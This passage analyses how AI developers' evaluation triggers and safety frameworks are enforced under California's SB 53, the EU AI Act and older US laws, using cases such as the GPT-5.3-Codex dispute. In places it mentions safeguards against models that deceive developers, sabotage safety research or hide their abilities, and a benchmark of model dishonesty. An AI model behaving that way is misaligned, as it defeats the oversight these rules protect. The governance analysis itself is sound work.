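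Anthropic has since given METR more access. For a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) commissioned reviews from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and from METR, and published both. The report covered evidence up to 20 August 2025, and Anthropic finalised the report 67 days later, on 26 October. A review on that timescale can improve the next decision but comes too late to stop a training run that has passed its trigger.

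METR then reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), written by METR staff who had seen some non-public material, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Checking dates and signatures would not have produced this criticism. It concerns the strength of Anthropic's case and is not a finding that the risk was high or that Anthropic had broken its policy.

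METR's 11-week study of research at Anthropic later in 2026 shows that a developer can also give an evaluator much longer access. An auditor who arrives after the tests depends on the records that staff kept, but an embedded evaluator could watch a training run approach its trigger, confirm which checkpoint the testers used, and object to a small token budget in time for it to be raised.

Both still depend on the developer's cooperation. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it planned another METR review after the cyber incidents, but a company that invites a reviewer can also decide how much to show and when to end the review. Confidentiality agreements may prevent the reviewer from publishing the most important details.

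A shallow test is the hardest of the four failures for a reviewer to rule out. Records can show when a test was run, which checkpoint was tested and whether a result exists. But to find out whether the testers missed an ability, someone has to test the model again with better elicitation. Even if that test doesn't find the ability, the model may still have it.

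## What the law makes binding

Until 2026, a developer mostly risked embarrassment if an employee or outside evaluator established that it had missed its own trigger. Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a fine from a large developer that breaks its published framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that neglect their duty to evaluate the riskiest models. Neither law sets how much a model may grow between tests, so the developer's own wording still matters a great deal.

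### California's duty to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies its main duties to any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model with 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is over the threshold.

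Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

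The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the review of risk assessments before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The list does not include a testing interval, so a developer must test at a set interval, such as every fourfold increase in effective compute, only if it has promised to.

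Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act does not specify how to count violations. If a developer skipped three tests during one training run, the Attorney General could argue for three violations and the developer for one.

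The legislature considered stricter versions. An earlier draft, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". From 2030, it would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols and to send a summary to the Attorney General. The enacted law does not require such an audit, which is the most direct way to discover a missed test. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

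### What counts as a violation

SB 53 penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so whether a missed test is a violation depends on the framework's wording. It is a violation if the framework says "we will evaluate" but not if it says "we may evaluate". If it says "we aim to evaluate", the Attorney General would have to show that the developer never really had that aim, for instance because it assigned no staff or computers to the work. The law sets no minimum strength for these commitments, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to change "will" to "aim to" before the framework is published.

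The Act also leaves some doubt about when it begins to cover a model. The framework has to apply to "frontier models", which the Act defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and skips a test that its trigger requires at 6 × 10^25, it could argue that the partly trained model was not yet a frontier model. The Attorney General could reply that the Act counts a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts such a run, so the legislature must have meant to cover the run from the beginning. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, but a developer could remove the doubt by stating in its framework that the trigger applies to every run it expects to exceed 10^26 operations.

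A developer may also change the trigger. If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The Act does not define "material", as Zhu points out, and does not require the state to approve the change. Nor does it settle which text applies before the new one is published. A developer might drop its fourfold rule internally on 1 March, skip a test on 10 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. It would have met the publication deadline, but its public framework would still have contained the rule on 10 March. The published rule probably binds until the developer publicly replaces it, because the Act requires developers to comply with the framework they publish.

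The duty to justify changes does not seem to have made them easier to follow. Zhu found that, on a strict reading, 60 per cent of material changes were silent in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent in five revisions afterwards. He draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, and one of the five later revisions was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic does not regard as its framework under SB 53. A developer can give a good justification for changing its framework without listing every change. Zhu proposes such a list as the remedy.

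The Act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer has complied with its framework, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only the statements, so a developer that honestly but wrongly believed it had tested on time might escape a penalty for saying so but would still have failed to comply.

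### How the Attorney General might find out

SB 53 creates three main sources of information about testing. The first is a transparency report, which a large developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The developer must summarise its risk assessments under its framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can include all this in a system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model. The Act does not require the developer to report the date of each test or the model's compute at that point, so readers may be unable to tell whether a test took place in March or May.

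SB 53 defines deployment more clearly than some company policies do. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a few partner companies for their own work would normally count as deployment. Anthropic's policy left "public deployment" undefined, which caused much of the argument over Claude Mythos Preview.

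Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. This falls short of a calendar trigger because the developer may choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and because the duty to summarise "any" assessment assumes that the developer has made one. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has sent them. Still, the office would notice if a company that had promised quarterly assessments sent nothing for six months.

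Employees are probably the best source of information about violations. The Act protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, and it lets them report directly to the Attorney General. Since failing to comply with the framework is a violation, an engineer who knows that a test came two months late can report it without showing that anyone was in danger. If the company punishes the engineer, and the engineer shows that the report contributed, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

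Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to whoever reported a problem, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Anthropic already had such a channel for its voluntary policy. The law adds the monthly updates and, more importantly, a way to report to someone outside the company who can bring a case.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

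The first public dispute under SB 53 began less than six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI had classed the model as High risk in cybersecurity. At that level, its Preparedness Framework called for protections against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project's accusation concerned these safeguards rather than a missed test: it said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

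OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It read the framework as requiring the extra protections only if High cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in proxy evaluations and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

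Critics disputed both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

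The case would have been easier to judge if the framework had stated more clearly when the protections applied. If the critics' reading is right, the model's autonomy is irrelevant and the only question is whether the protections were in place. If OpenAI's reading is right, the answer depends on the model's autonomy, which the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. The Attorney General would have to prove the violation, so weak measurement tends to help the developer.

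Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Midas Project could not itself sue for the penalty. The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act itself does not specify how often to evaluate.

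Under Measure 1.2 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, a company that signs the Code will run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at appropriate "trigger points" throughout a model's life. The company may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, compute used at run time, or the tools the model can access. It must also complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's two steps from 2024, except that a regulator receives the company's choice of trigger points and its reasons for them.

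The list in Measure 1.2 covers most of the gaps that a compute trigger leaves. A signatory could test at every doubling of training compute, every three months, before first internal use, and whenever it raises a model's run-time budget tenfold, but the Code sets none of these numbers. The word "appropriate" lets the company choose the spacing, subject to the Commission's view of whether its reasons are good enough. METR's (2025) outline for such frameworks calls for specific trigger points throughout development and deployment, for both lighter and full evaluations.

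Measure 7.6 sets a firmer deadline. A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will reach the market within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The rule serves much the same purpose as Anthropic's old six-month clause. It does not cover models that the developer uses only internally.

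Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet those duties, while other companies must show it another way. Meta therefore has to evaluate its models too, but has not accepted the Code's trigger points.

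The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A business that builds on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office, but only the Commission can impose a fine.

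Missing a trigger point does not automatically lead to a fine, because the fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the Code. The Commission would probably first ask for the test records. If the signatory had missed its own trigger points, it could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had evaluated the model properly, and the Commission could then examine whether it had breached its duty under the Act, intentionally or negligently. The Commission could also fine a company solely for refusing to hand over the records.

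The AI Office is also better placed than the public to notice when a developer drops a trigger from its framework. As Zhu notes, signatories must send it each framework update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Office can then compare the old and new versions itself.

### New York, Illinois and federal law

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it cannot apply to a test that a developer missed in 2026. The Act follows California's approach. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The higher maximum for later violations gives developers more reason to correct a fault when they might otherwise accept the penalty as a routine cost.

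State laws of this kind, which include Illinois's SB 315, can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, or only for failing to publish one or for lying about it. Under the second, weaker kind of law, a developer that missed a test and admitted it would face no penalty.

Federal law could also change developers' obligations in California. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The statute remains in force unless Congress or a valid federal regulation displaces it, or a court finds it unlawful.

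The effect of replacing SB 53 with a federal law would depend on what the new law required. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 but preferred a national standard, has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish a framework and make it an explicit violation to lie about complying with it. Its summary of the proposal does not include a penalty for failing to comply with the framework. If Congress replaced SB 53 with only those requirements, a developer could miss a trigger in its framework, report the lapse truthfully and face no fine.

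### The documents that developers wrote for these laws

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document for regulators alongside an older safety policy. xAI seems to have kept a single framework. Which document contains a trigger matters a great deal to anyone who wants to enforce it.

| Document | Legal purpose | What it contains on the timing of tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | SB 53 and the EU Code | Tests before deployment; lighter tests that OpenAI "may" run "from time to time"; a decision every six months on whether to update its report |
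| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 and other regulatory requirements | Tiers for judging results; neither Anthropic's summary nor the changelog mentions an interval |
| xAI's framework | SB 53 | No provision on timing when METR surveyed it in December 2025 |

OpenAI's document is the most detailed on timing. Before deploying a model within the document's scope, OpenAI runs automated evaluations and compares the results with levels fixed in advance. It will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined, for example by further post-training. Its two examples of trigger points for lighter tests are the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. OpenAI does not mention an amount of compute or a period of fine-tuning.

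Signatories of the EU Code "will" run lighter evaluations at their trigger points, while OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them. If OpenAI never ran one, California's Attorney General would struggle to identify a broken promise. The European Commission might find more specific commitments in the full framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, which OpenAI says the public document summarizes. Responsibility for compliance also falls on different companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU.

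Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage, and loss of control. Zhu reproduces its changelog, which lists an initial version from December 2025 and three revisions by July 2026. All three revisions changed the levels at which Anthropic judges a risk. Anthropic has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so the public cannot check what the framework required in April 2026, for example. A regulator investigating a test from that month would have to get the text from Anthropic.

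xAI's change concerns a threshold rather than a trigger, but it has a similar effect on enforcement. Until June 2026, its framework accepted a model for deployment only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A result of 60 per cent would have been a plain failure. The new version applies general criteria for acceptable risk with a margin of safety, and a regulator would have to argue about what is acceptable.

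Zhu counted 44 material changes in that revision and found no published account of it. SB 53 requires a justification within 30 days for a material modification, so the missing account is worth a regulator's attention, but it does not establish a breach. The Act applies "material" to the framework as a whole, while Zhu applies it to single commitments, and he does not accuse xAI of breaking the law.

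### Do developers keep ambitious promises out of the binding text?

Developers' own explanations partly confirm the possible criticism that they put their minimum promises in the legal document and their ambitious ones where nobody can enforce them. Anthropic wrote that it would use its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". That policy would reflect what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI says that its governance framework meets "baseline legal requirements" and that it will use the Preparedness Framework where its practices go further.

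The separation is defensible. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may use different definitions and does not depend on the compute thresholds in the law. A company that could be fined over anything in its policy would also commit to less. If the only alternative is no ambitious policy, the public is better off with an ambitious voluntary one.

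Anthropic's binding compliance framework covers some subjects that its voluntary policy no longer does. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 version of the voluntary policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, all of which the compliance framework covers. Zhu also found that version 3.0 moved Anthropic's commitments on security audits out of the voluntary policy and into a compliance document.

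The timing of tests, however, does seem to be voluntary. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is in its voluntary policy, and OpenAI's "plausible chance" test is in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a roadmap of safety goals, which is weaker still. Williams and Freund note that the company describes these goals as "no hard commitments".

Anthropic argued in December 2025 that SB 53 ensures that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger from its voluntary policy and didn't mention the removal in its announcement. It could treat the change as outside the Act because it was already using a separate document to meet its SB 53 duties, and the law can prevent quiet abandonment only of commitments in the document it covers.

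In February 2026, during the Codex dispute, the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the text that SB 53 made binding. In May, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so a similar accusation about the Preparedness Framework would now have to overcome the objection that it concerns the wrong document.

The Attorney General could answer that objection by noting that SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, not its title, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy both fit that description, and OpenAI says that its two documents "together describe" its practices. But the Act requires a developer to publish and follow "a" framework, which suggests that the developer may choose which one. A court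 could reasonably rule for either side. Under either ruling, a developer that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could still violate the Act's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it said the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests. The law could, for example, require them to include a testing schedule in the designated framework. Developers would still choose the interval, but they could no longer keep the schedule in a document that nobody can enforce.

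### Consumer protection, securities and contract

Older laws apply whether or not a developer has a framework under SB 53. The most promising are the laws against deceiving consumers, which state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission enforce. The Commission has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as having deceived its customers, and the same argument could be made about a safety policy. But a promise is not false just because the company later breaks it, so an enforcer would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it kept advertising a practice it knew it had stopped.

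Florida has used this kind of law against OpenAI, though not over evaluations. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state sued on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT for the public, including children. The state alleged deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and other wrongs, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, damages and an injunction. The case shows that a state can bring such a claim against a frontier developer, but it does not test whether a safety framework counts as a promise to consumers.

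A private person has a harder time enforcing a safety promise. In one California case, the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines product-defect claims with claims of unfair competition and "negligent undertaking", both of which could in principle apply to a broken safety promise. Negligent undertaking occurs when someone takes on a task to protect others, performs it carelessly and causes harm. For a missed evaluation, the injured person would have to prove that the developer had undertaken the test to protect people like them and that testing on time would have prevented the injury, which few plaintiffs could do.

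Investors can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares. They generally have to show that the statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. Courts are reluctant to treat general aspirations as statements of fact. In a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard, a federal appeals court held that a corporate ethics code was aspirational and that the chief executive's breach did not make it a false statement. Courts would probably treat "We aim to evaluate our models regularly" the same way, but not "We evaluated this model on 1 March", which is a factual claim that records can disprove.

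Contract law enforces agreements, and a policy on a website is ordinarily not one. A large customer or a government agency could make a trigger binding by writing it into its purchase contract. If the developer then missed a test, the buyer could end the contract or claim damages, though the damages would be small if the model had caused it no loss. A right to see the test records, or to stop paying until the test was complete, would be more useful to the buyer than a claim for damages.

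### The same missed test under two verbs

Suppose a developer's framework under SB 53 calls for testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and the developer fully tests a model on 1 January. Its next model reaches four times that model's effective compute on 1 March. The developer does not test the new model until 1 May, releases it on 1 June, and states in the transparency report that it followed its framework.

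| Who might act | "We will evaluate before fourfold growth" | "We aim to evaluate before fourfold growth" |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General, over the test | Strong case: the test was two months late. Up to $1 million | Weak case without evidence that the developer made no real attempt |
| California's Attorney General, over the June statement | False, unless the developer believed it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Up to another $1 million | Probably true |
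| European Commission, if the developer signed the Code | A missed trigger point, and evidence that the developer neglected its duty under the AI Act | Much the same, since the duty comes from the AI Act; a trigger the developer only aims to meet may itself fall short of the Code |
| A consumer-protection enforcer | Possible, if the developer kept advertising a rule that it knew it was not following | Difficult |
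| An investor | Possible, if the false June statement caused a loss | Very difficult |
| A customer whose contract includes the clause | Breach of contract, but perhaps no loss | Breach only if the developer made no honest attempt |

Under "will", the developer could still argue that effective compute had grown only 3.8 times by 1 May, so the test was on time. The Attorney General could not refute this without the developer's measurements. A framework that specifies how the developer measures growth, and requires it to keep the records, would remove most of this defence.

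Under "aims to", the developer could best show that it had tried by producing records of a test booked for late February, a team assigned to it, and a message explaining that a fault in the testing software had caused the delay. Without those records, the two-month gap would begin to suggest that the developer never had the aim, and the enforcer might have a case even under the weaker verb. A stated aim therefore has some legal force, but the enforcer has to prove what the company intended, whereas under "will" it only has to prove what the company did.
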